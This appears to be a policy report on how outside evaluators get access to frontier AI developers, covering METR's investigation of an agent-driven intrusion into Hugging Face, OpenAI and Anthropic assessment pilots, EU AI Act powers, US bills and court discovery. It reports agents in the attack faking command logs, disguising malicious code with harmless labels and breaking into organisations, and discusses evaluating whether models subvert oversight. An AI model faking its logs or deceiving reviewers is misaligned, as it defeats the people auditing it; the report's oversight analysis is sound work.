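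OpenAI gave the investigators more access as the work went on. It had planned a two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and added a set of 1,196 transcripts, found by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. To check that set, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other auditors who depend on a company for records could use a similar check to find out whether much is missing.

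The extra visits greatly improved the report. Until the third one, the investigators thought that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, was a stage in a group project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one that was directing much of the work. The investigators corrected this mistake with more records, more time and answers from OpenAI's staff, and did not need access to weights or activations.

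At least 7% of the transcripts contained faked commands, because agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The fakes METR noticed were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. An auditor who relies on logs has to consider that the model under investigation may have altered them.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw chain of thought, but OpenAI let them publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the main model, some figures, and parts of some agents' names. METR said that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

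OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting the quotations. Another 70 short passages could have contained clues to its training methods, though only someone who has read them can judge how serious that risk was. They would have been useless to a rival for training a model, so that can't have been the worry.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. METR also acknowledged that, while drafting the report, its staff were aware they might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. METR stands by its conclusions, but even an unpaid evaluator may want a company to invite it back.

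### The promise of employee-like access

Developers soon promised evaluators much more access than a few days with selected records. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for embedded evaluators in September, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Altman said evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access" to internal systems.

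Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the Accord to partner with independent outside auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than Altman's, because a company could partner with an evaluator and show it very little. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI later presented its pilot as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise.

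"Employee-like" access is a vague term, but it need not include the weights, since OpenAI and other developers keep most of their own staff away from them. Employees are usually free to look something up because it seems odd, read what colleagues have written about it, and ask whoever is likely to know. An evaluator could do all of this without access to the weights.

Outside experts tried to make the promise more specific. GovAI recommended that assessments run continuously, that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and that both sides agree on how to escalate disputes. It said the assessments should cover, at a minimum, how a company monitors its internal AI agents, what it permits them to do, and whether its models are aligned. AI Evaluator Forum had asked in an open letter for private conversations with staff and for editorial control. At the end of September, Apollo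 Research called for "employee-equivalent access".

OpenAI published its own list of four areas and seven principles for assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under one principle, the company should get time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. Security researchers often give companies time to fix software flaws in the same way. The delay makes less sense for a finding that a model deceives its testers, because the problem may have no quick fix and knowing about it is of little use to a criminal.

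### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, which Mowshowitz quotes, with the terms that Apollo Research and Transluce published.

| Evaluator | Arrangement | Subject | What it can use | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people inside OpenAI for four months | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, some of them unreleased; training data; test results; records of changes to training; some researchers | Two reports, after redactions |
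| Goodfire | Interpretability researchers inside OpenAI, using Goodfire's own platform | Problems that arise during training | Model internals | Findings as the work progresses, though the main audience is OpenAI's staff |
| METR | Two planned assessments | First, misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including any that its own tests missed | Checkpoints to sample from; records of training, tests and monitoring | Findings, after redactions |
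| Transluce | Staff on site for six weeks from early December | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chain of thought; selected tests; many past transcripts; safety documents | Findings on released models, after redactions |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment. OpenAI pays for computing and supplies the devices and workspace. Each person Transluce sends needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the six-week pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Afterwards, Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. The two plan a broader follow-up assessment in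 early 2027.

The protocol OpenAI applies to embedded assessments also covers conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. In other industries, cooling-off periods delay when staff can move between an auditor and the company it audits.

Goodfire is the only one of the four assigned to analyse a model's internals, so its researchers presumably read activations. Transluce's terms list outputs, tests and documents, but don't include activations. METR will run checkpoints and read their outputs. Apollo gets checkpoints, plus tools and computing power for its own tests, which might include probes, the method it campaigned for in May. None of the four is known to have a copy of the weights.

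Goodfire's independence is harder to judge than that of the others, partly because it will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire is evidently willing to say no to OpenAI, but it might also hope for a better offer.

### What each restriction protects

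Evaluators work on OpenAI's premises and devices, which already addresses most of the risk to its weights, so the other restrictions need a different justification. The table sorts the main restrictions from the Hugging Face investigation and the November pilots by the interest each seems to serve best.

| Restriction | What it mainly protects | Cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators work on site, on the company's devices | Weights | Low, though the company can watch what they do |
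| The company approves the evaluators' staff | Weights and trade secrets | Low if it screens only for security and conflicts; high if it rejects critics |
| Nobody may use the model behind the Hugging Face attack | Weights and public safety | High: investigators could not rerun the model to test their explanations |
| Evaluators must ask for records and cannot search for them | Trade secrets | High when they don't know what exists |
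| No access to the company's internal messages | Trade secrets | High for questions about how staff handled a problem |
| Evaluators may talk freely only to pre-approved staff | Trade secrets and control over findings | High: staff can't raise a concern privately |
| The company must confirm what staff say before evaluators publish it | Control over findings, and accuracy | Depends on how often the company refuses |
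| The company redacts reports | Trade secrets | Readers can't check the evidence |
| The company agrees or sets the questions and dates | Control over findings | Whole subjects may go unexamined |
| No published results about internal-only models | Control over findings, and some trade secrets | High: these may be the riskiest models |

Several of these could reasonably go in another row or column. For instance, a narrow list of questions also saves time, and the three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack could hardly have answered 20 questions in six days. But a company worried only about its workload would let the evaluators choose which seven to answer.

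The rule about internal messages is better justified than its critics acknowledge, because an evaluator who could search years of messages would find many short secrets unrelated to safety. A company could address this by opening only the channels relevant to the audit, such as those where staff discussed a particular training run.

The rule on conversations with employees is harder to justify. According to NPR, if someone who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI has a fair reason to want to know who is discussing its training methods with outsiders. But Apollo's staff are already bound by confidentiality rules, and the employees most likely to approach them uninvited are those with a concern their managers haven't dealt with. Under the rule, these employees can't discuss that concern with Apollo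 without OpenAI finding out.

OpenAI also controls how evaluators use what employees tell them. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. (This attestation is a statement by the company, unrelated to the signed reports that enclaves produce.) If an engineer told Apollo that the company ignored an alarm during training, for example, Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could look for the alarm in the training records. If it found nothing there, it could still say publicly that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

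Some rule like this is reasonable because engineers misremember things and a casual remark is poor evidence. An evaluator with full editorial control could report the remark as unconfirmed, but the agreement lets OpenAI decide whether readers hear about it at all, unless Apollo has other evidence.

The terms on redaction are better for Apollo. OpenAI can remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions. OpenAI could still remove the evidence for an unfavourable finding as confidential, leaving the published finding with little support.

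If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it goes first to its contact at the company, then to OpenAI's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee. The committee has authority over the company and will receive Transluce's complete findings, including anything withheld from the public. It is independent of OpenAI's management but still part of OpenAI's governance. Brundage and colleagues had proposed that an outside body settle such disputes, but Transluce's terms don't provide for one.

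### A ban on results about unreleased models

Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but the agreement prevents Transluce from publishing any results about such models. This restriction is difficult to explain as a security measure, which makes it useful for judging OpenAI's motives.

The ban does not protect the weights. If Transluce reported that an internal model deceived its users in 4% of tests, the figure would not help a thief steal the model, and a competitor would learn little from it about how OpenAI had trained the model. Transluce might need to include sensitive details to explain the result, but OpenAI can already redact those. The ban therefore matters most for findings that contain nothing OpenAI could redact.

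OpenAI might reply that the existence of an unreleased model is a secret. Rivals could learn from even a carefully edited result how capable its next product is or when to expect it, and a research prototype may behave badly in ways that OpenAI intends to fix before anyone outside uses it. These ordinary business reasons would justify withholding a model's name and abilities, or delaying publication until its release. They are less convincing grounds for banning every kind of result, particularly since Apollo Research and others argue that models can do serious harm while a company is still using them only internally.

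OpenAI has also shown that it can manage without such a ban. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the model that mainly drove the attack as an internal-only research prototype that the company did not intend to release. In August, METR published dozens of pages about that model's behaviour, including quotations from its reasoning, and OpenAI protected its secrets by redacting them. Under Transluce's terms, METR could not have published most of its report.

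The circumstances were different, since the attack was already public and OpenAI had shut the model down. A report on a model still in use might reveal more. Even so, the August report shows that a report can describe an internal model's behaviour in detail without publishing the company's methods. The ban in the November agreement seems to protect OpenAI's reputation and product plans more than its weights.

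Its practical effect depends on what the committee does. If Transluce finds something alarming in an internal model, the committee will learn about it and could order a change. The public, other developers and most lawmakers would have no way of knowing there had been a problem.

### Critics, and three dismissals

The evaluators don't claim to have the access Altman promised. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research, which had called for employee-equivalent access less than two months earlier, says its pilot has "scoped rules of access".

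Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what evaluators have missed. Mowshowitz praises OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible evaluators, but thinks it has retreated from its promise.

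OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

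Starting small is a sensible way to test an arrangement that hardly anyone has tried, and the terms for Apollo and METR include access to checkpoints and training records that outsiders had rarely seen. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these limits, because GovAI and AI Evaluator Forum had both published detailed recommendations two months earlier.

OpenAI added to the suspicion on October 9, when it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the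 company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. After the dismissals, the three said they worried OpenAI was backing away from embedded evaluation. When the company announced the November pilots, Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

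These accounts don't establish who is right, and both could be partly true. An employee assigned to help an evaluator can still tell it more than the company's rules allow, and a company can enforce such rules more strictly against people who have annoyed it. Whatever happened, employees who saw colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute involving an evaluator have good reason to be careful what they tell the next one. Clear written rules on what staff may share would help them and make it easier for OpenAI to show that it had fired someone for breaking a rule.

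### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic has similar secrets to protect but has given METR more freedom. Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment and have roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues. IT之家 reports that Anthropic doesn't pay METR, which also refuses donations from AI companies and their employees and relies instead on individuals, charities and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

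The rules on publication are also more favourable to METR, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic can't veto a report and can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

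Anthropic's choices weaken the argument that security requires OpenAI's tighter limits. Both companies would lose a great deal if a rival learned their methods, and both keep evaluators on company equipment, but only OpenAI is known to require approval before evaluators talk with staff. Anthropic may be being careless. Its arrangement with METR began only in October, the same month that Cathedral's agents reached Anthropic's internal messages through third-party software, so it's too early to conclude from the absence of a leak through METR that open conversations are safe.

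The first results also show that little of the evidence may reach the public. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

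That is a plausible reason, because an account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help its rivals do the same. Anyone who thinks developers are already moving too fast would also see some public interest in withholding it. But the redactions are a bigger problem for readers here than they would be in a simple test with a clear result. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Readers who might interpret the evidence differently can't do so without seeing it.

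METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to NPR, the redacted report still raised concerns about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation. A heavily redacted report from an evaluator with wide access can evidently be more informative than a full report from one that saw little, but readers have to trust the evaluator much more.

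Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look more independent than it is, because bank examiners work for the government and a bank can't ask them to leave, whereas METR is there by invitation. Critics quoted by IT之家 see a potential conflict of interest in this, cite problems in the auditing industry, and want stronger government regulation.

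Besides METR, Anthropic works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It is also in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate. By those standards, METR is an easy choice. A big consulting firm has experience of auditing organisations, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so readers will want to know about any other business it does with Anthropic. Hugging Face has plenty of expertise, but its platform distributes open models that compete with Anthropic's.

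### Turning access into evidence

An evaluator with generous access can still produce a poor audit, as Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, pointed out about METR's work at Anthropic. She said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

OpenAI gave the three investigators of the Hugging Face attack about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The investigators had six days, which was far too little time to read them all. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one and 130,000 hours, or 65 years of full-time work, for the whole set.

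They handed most of the reading to AI agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that these assistants made mistakes a competent person would not have made. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the assistants lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed.

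The investigators would have gained more from additional weeks, more people, or a different company's model to check the first model's work than from more transcripts. Even ten times as many transcripts from OpenAI would not have solved this problem. Some of METR's most convincing results came from simple tests it could describe precisely, such as tracing 100 random messages back to their authors.

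Evaluators can't always get better conditions, but they can report the conditions they had. Transluce plans to do this using AEF-1, a standard published by AI Evaluator Forum on the minimum conditions evaluators should operate under. Readers need this information to interpret an evaluator's findings. A report of no sign of deception means something very different if the evaluator had six weeks with a few models than if it could search every record of a training run.

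Disclosure would be even more useful if many evaluators used the same format. When a developer refuses a request on security grounds, outsiders usually can't tell whether the refusal is justified. But if several reports listed what evaluators had asked for and what each company had refused, readers could see when one developer routinely allowed something that another called too dangerous. The company that refused would then have to explain how its situation was different.

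The method depends on evaluators describing their limits frankly, and they have reasons not to. They need the company's permission to return, and METR has acknowledged that such considerations influenced how it wrote about OpenAI. Some limits are also hard to describe. In its report on Anthropic, METR noted that it had difficulty describing a few redactions without revealing what the company had asked it to leave out.

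## What the law can compel and how it protects what is disclosed

The evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic are there by invitation, so each company can limit what they see or decline to have them back. A law can take that choice away, but whoever then gets access, such as a regulator, a licensed auditor or an opponent in a lawsuit, has to protect the company's secrets. The European Union has gone furthest in giving a government access to frontier models. American states have mostly asked for documents, and bills in Congress range from audits by licensed organisations to a duty to hand over the weights.

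### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. *Article 92* (European Commission online text) lets the AI Office evaluate a model if the documents it has obtained don't show whether the developer is complying, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the interface through which other programs send requests to a model.

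Article 92 mentions source code but not weights. Engineers write the code that trains and runs a model, whereas the weights come out of the training, so a right to see the code doesn't obviously include the weights. The European Commission removed much of the doubt in July 2026, when it adopted detailed rules for these evaluations in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. A request may cover the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" during use, which seems broad enough to include reading and steering activations. The Commission can also ask for every level of access that the developer's employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

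The Commission could inspect the weights on the developer's own servers without taking a copy, because the rules don't mention transferring the file and they limit access to what suits the evaluation's objectives. But they don't prohibit the Commission from demanding a copy. A developer could challenge such a demand in the EU's courts, because implementing rules can fill in the details of a law but can't add powers to it. The Commission could reply that Article 92 grants access to "the model", and that a model consists largely of its weights.

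Developers can watch evaluators who work on their machines, so the rules also let the Commission require a developer to switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require. This keeps test questions and suspicions secret, but it also removes one of the main ways a security team would notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's login. The Commission could reduce that risk by letting the developer keep recording how much data leaves the system, but not the content of the tests.

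Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts count against an expert's independence but don't automatically disqualify anyone. This may be awkward, because Apollo Research and METR gained much of their experience under agreements with developers. The Commission must also assess an expert's security protocols, but the rules set no particular standard for them, such as one of RAND's security levels, which distinguish an organisation that can stop amateurs from one that can stop a crime syndicate.

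### What happens to the secrets afterwards

*Article 78* of the AI Act, as published online by the Future of Life Institute, requires anyone who helps apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only "strictly necessary" data, must have adequate cybersecurity, and must delete the data once they no longer need it.

The necessity rule gives developers a good argument against handing over weights. If evaluators could reach the same conclusion on the developer's servers, a copy would not be strictly necessary. German judges have reasoned similarly about trade secrets in competition cases. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a 2024 decision in which Germany's Federal Supreme Court required disclosure to be "suitable, necessary, and appropriate". This test would rarely protect a developer that refused every form of access, because the regulator would then lack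 a less intrusive way to get an answer.

Article 78 takes its exceptions from the EU's trade-secrets directive, including one for people who reveal misconduct in the public interest. Margoni and King (2026) read the Act as making transparency and secrecy limit each other, with neither automatically taking priority. An expert who discovered that a developer had falsified its test results might therefore be able to disclose that, but it is hard to imagine the exception justifying the publication of weights. The Commission may also share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to protect it adequately.

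A company's secrets can also reach a competitor through the Commission's case file. Suppose the Commission moves to fine OpenAI, and the file includes documents from Anthropic. OpenAI has a right to defend itself, so it receives every document that the Commission's preliminary findings mention, with business secrets blacked out. OpenAI's outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the whole file without redactions, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. OpenAI has to name them in advance, and they can't pass on what they read. If they go to work for OpenAI or one of its competitors within three years of the investigation, they must tell the Commission and confirm that they no longer have access to the documents, but they may still remember details such as a training method.

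The Commission can withhold a document from these advisers in exceptional cases, if the likely harm from disclosure outweighs the document's importance to the defence. A file of model weights would be an obvious candidate for withholding. If the Commission decides to release something over a company's objection, it must wait at least a week after notifying the company, which gives the company time to ask a court to intervene.

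### What counts as "adequate" access

The Commission will evaluate few models itself. Developers and the evaluators they choose will do most of the testing under the AI Act, and the EU's Code of Practice describes how they should do it. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute) assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

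Appendix 3.4 of the chapter entitles evaluation teams to "adequate access" to the model, including activations, gradients, logits and the chain of thought "as appropriate", along with the version with the fewest safeguards. Teams should also get relevant training data, enough computing power and enough time. Appendix 3.5 also requires outside evaluators, who are entitled to adequate access under Appendix 3.4.

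The Code therefore treats white-box access as something outsiders may need. But it doesn't specify when activations are appropriate or who decides, so in practice the developer decides first and the AI Office can object later. It also doesn't require developers to give outsiders the same access as their own staff. A company could give its own team activations and an outside team only the chain of thought, then argue that both had adequate access for the tests they ran. Apollo Research wants official guidelines to clarify what Appendix 3.5 requires, including equal access for internal and external teams.

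Appendix 3.4 requires developers to take account of the security risks of deeper access and "implement appropriate security measures". A developer might argue that no measure would be good enough for a particular evaluator, but the wording gives little support for refusing deeper access to all evaluators. Under the Code, developers should also register every device that stores an unreleased model's weights, limit how many people can access the weights, and use secure enclaves where appropriate. A developer that sent its weights to an auditor's office would have trouble meeting those objectives, so the Code points towards analysis on the developer's own systems.

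A developer can go without outside evaluators if its model is similar to, or safer than, one it has already assessed. It can also do so if it searches early and finds nobody qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. To qualify, an evaluator needs expertise, appropriate information security and a willingness to protect confidential information. A developer could avoid outside evaluation by setting the security requirement so high that every candidate failed.

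An official assessment of evaluators would make that harder. In July 2026 the AI Office and experts from 19 organisations discussed a system for scoring evaluators' qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* says evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scoring would help establish who can examine a model, but not how deeply they can examine it.

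### The first inquiries

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

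The Commission's interest in OpenAI and Anthropic follows the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into Hugging Face and three other organisations. As of December 6 it had not opened formal proceedings. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Proceedings could begin in December or January. The Commission can ask for access to a model before opening proceedings, but nothing in its statement suggests that it has asked for access here.

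The Commission's authority over these incidents is also in dispute, because the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. The main model in the attack on Hugging Face was an unreleased prototype. If the exemption applies, the Commission might be able to inspect the weights of every model OpenAI sells in Europe but not those of the model that caused the most concern.

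People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code partly supports that view, since its signatories agree to assess risks throughout development, but a voluntary code can't extend the law. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions". Courts would have to decide whether that phrase covers a test that was supposed to stay in a simulation.

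### What American laws and bills would require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, but they must justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years. The law doesn't give anyone a right to examine a model.

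Its duty to report "critical safety incidents" is also narrow. Goyal and colleagues note that the attack on Hugging Face did not trigger a mandatory report, because the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer might therefore have no duty under this provision to tell California that a foreign intelligence service had copied its frontier model.

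New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and since amended to resemble California's law, takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days, and sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. It doesn't require developers to hand over weights either.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026, would go further. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the auditors, called independent verification organisations, under rules due within 180 days, according to the *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Licensing could answer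 the developers' complaint that evaluators haven't proved they can protect what they see, but only if the rules set strict security requirements.

The bill also closes the gap in California's definition. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the text from Trahan's office, defines any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone is hurt. If an auditor leaked the weights, the leak would therefore have to be reported to the government.

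The clearest American demand for weights is in a 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that their developers would have to provide code, training data, weights and architectural details on request. The material would go to the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* adds that a developer that failed to take part would be fined at least $1 million a day and could not release its model. Both this bill and the FRONTIER Act will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes them.

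| Law or bill | Who examines the model | What the developer must provide | Treatment of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2026 rules | The Commission or experts it appoints | Whatever access suits the evaluation | The Commission can request access |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published safety documents; incident reports | Theft is reportable if it causes death or injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | Much the same as in California, with faster reports | No duty to hand them over |
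| FRONTIER Act | Licensed auditors | Independent audits; transparency reports | Any unauthorised access is an incident |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Department of Energy | Code, training data, weights and architecture | The developer must hand them over on request |

Anthropic has circulated its own proposal, which Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving in court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Dropping the licence would allow more evaluators to work and stop officials from excluding critics. But developers would have to judge each evaluator's security, which would give them an easy reason to refuse one. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and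 Anthropic has said it will rewrite a passage that would override some state laws.

### How courts let opponents look

Courts regularly make companies show secrets to their legal opponents, whom they trust much less than an auditor. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees it and how. The strictest level of confidentiality usually limits access to the opponent's outside lawyers and approved experts, excluding its own employees. Experts often have to read source code in a locked room, on a computer with no internet connection, and can print only a few pages.

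In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case that began in December 2023, the newspaper wanted to find its articles in OpenAI's training data. OpenAI let experts for The Times and other newspapers search the data on two virtual machines (simulated computers on OpenAI's own systems) rather than sending it to The Times.

In November 2024, after those experts and lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles had gone. The newspapers' lawyers told the court they had no reason to think the deletion was intentional. OpenAI blamed a change to the machine's settings that the newspapers had requested.

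The inspection kept the training data on OpenAI's systems, but it also left the inspectors' work there. AI auditors who work on a developer's machines face the same risk. They could protect their work by regularly saving an encrypted copy of their notes and results with a neutral third party. The copy would be a few megabytes and contain no weights.

The court required OpenAI to hand over some material instead of only allowing inspection. In November 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but the judges thought the removal of personal details and the existing protective order gave enough protection. Neither of these disclosures involved weights, and a judge would have much more reason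 to prefer that weights be inspected in a locked room.

In litigation, a judge who works for neither side decides what the company must show, a safeguard that OpenAI's agreements with evaluators lack. The judge can also punish violations, and a lawyer who leaks a secret may lose the right to practise. But a court only orders disclosure relevant to a particular dispute, so it would not let The Times look for signs of scheming. The public may also never see evidence that the court keeps under seal.

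### The property objection

An American developer could object that a law forcing it to reveal secrets takes its property. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. The leading case on how this rule applies to trade secrets is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million producing health and safety data that it had to submit to the Environmental Protection Agency to register its pesticides. The law allowed the agency to use the data when considering competitors' applications, and to publish some of it. The Supreme Court agreed that trade secrets count as property and that the government can "take" them by disclosing them. Whether it had taken Monsanto's depended on what the law promised when the company submitted each piece of data.

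From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as a trade secret, so Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, and breaking it could be a taking. Monsanto had no such guarantee before 1972. After 1978, it knew how the agency might use its data and submitted it anyway in exchange for permission to sell its products. Even for data from the protected years, the Court would not stop the disclosure, and Monsanto could only claim compensation.

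This decision gives developers little help in challenging a confidential inspection. Monsanto complained that the agency would share the company's data with the public and rivals, but a developer keeps everything it had before if the inspector keeps its weights secret. Congress could also tell developers in advance that future models will be subject to inspection, which would weaken any claim that they expected secrecy. A developer would have a better case if a regulator promised confidentiality and then published the developer's training methods.

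The developer's best reply comes from *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not take part of farmers' raisin crops in return for letting them sell the rest. The Court said that selling raisins is not a special benefit the government can grant on the condition that farmers give up property, and it distinguished raisins from Monsanto's dangerous pesticides. A developer could argue that software is like raisins because companies have always sold it without a permit. Lawmakers who consider frontier models dangerous would compare them to pesticides, and developers' warnings about catastrophic misuse would support that comparison.

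Compensation would not undo a leak of weights from a government office. The developer might not receive any, because it is unclear whether the theft counts as a taking of property by the government when hackers steal something the government meant to protect.

### How safe is a regulator's copy?

In December 2020 hackers broke into the European Medicines Agency and obtained documents that Pfizer and BioNTech had submitted for approval of their Covid-19 vaccine. The companies said nobody had breached their own systems. Some of the documents appeared online the following month, and the agency said the hackers had altered some of them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

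The breach shows that a company's good security doesn't protect information once a regulator has its own copy. But the agency needed the data to approve the vaccine responsibly. The comparison understates the danger for AI, because a thief with documents about a vaccine still needs a factory and a great deal of expertise to make it, whereas someone with a model's weights and enough chips can run the model immediately.

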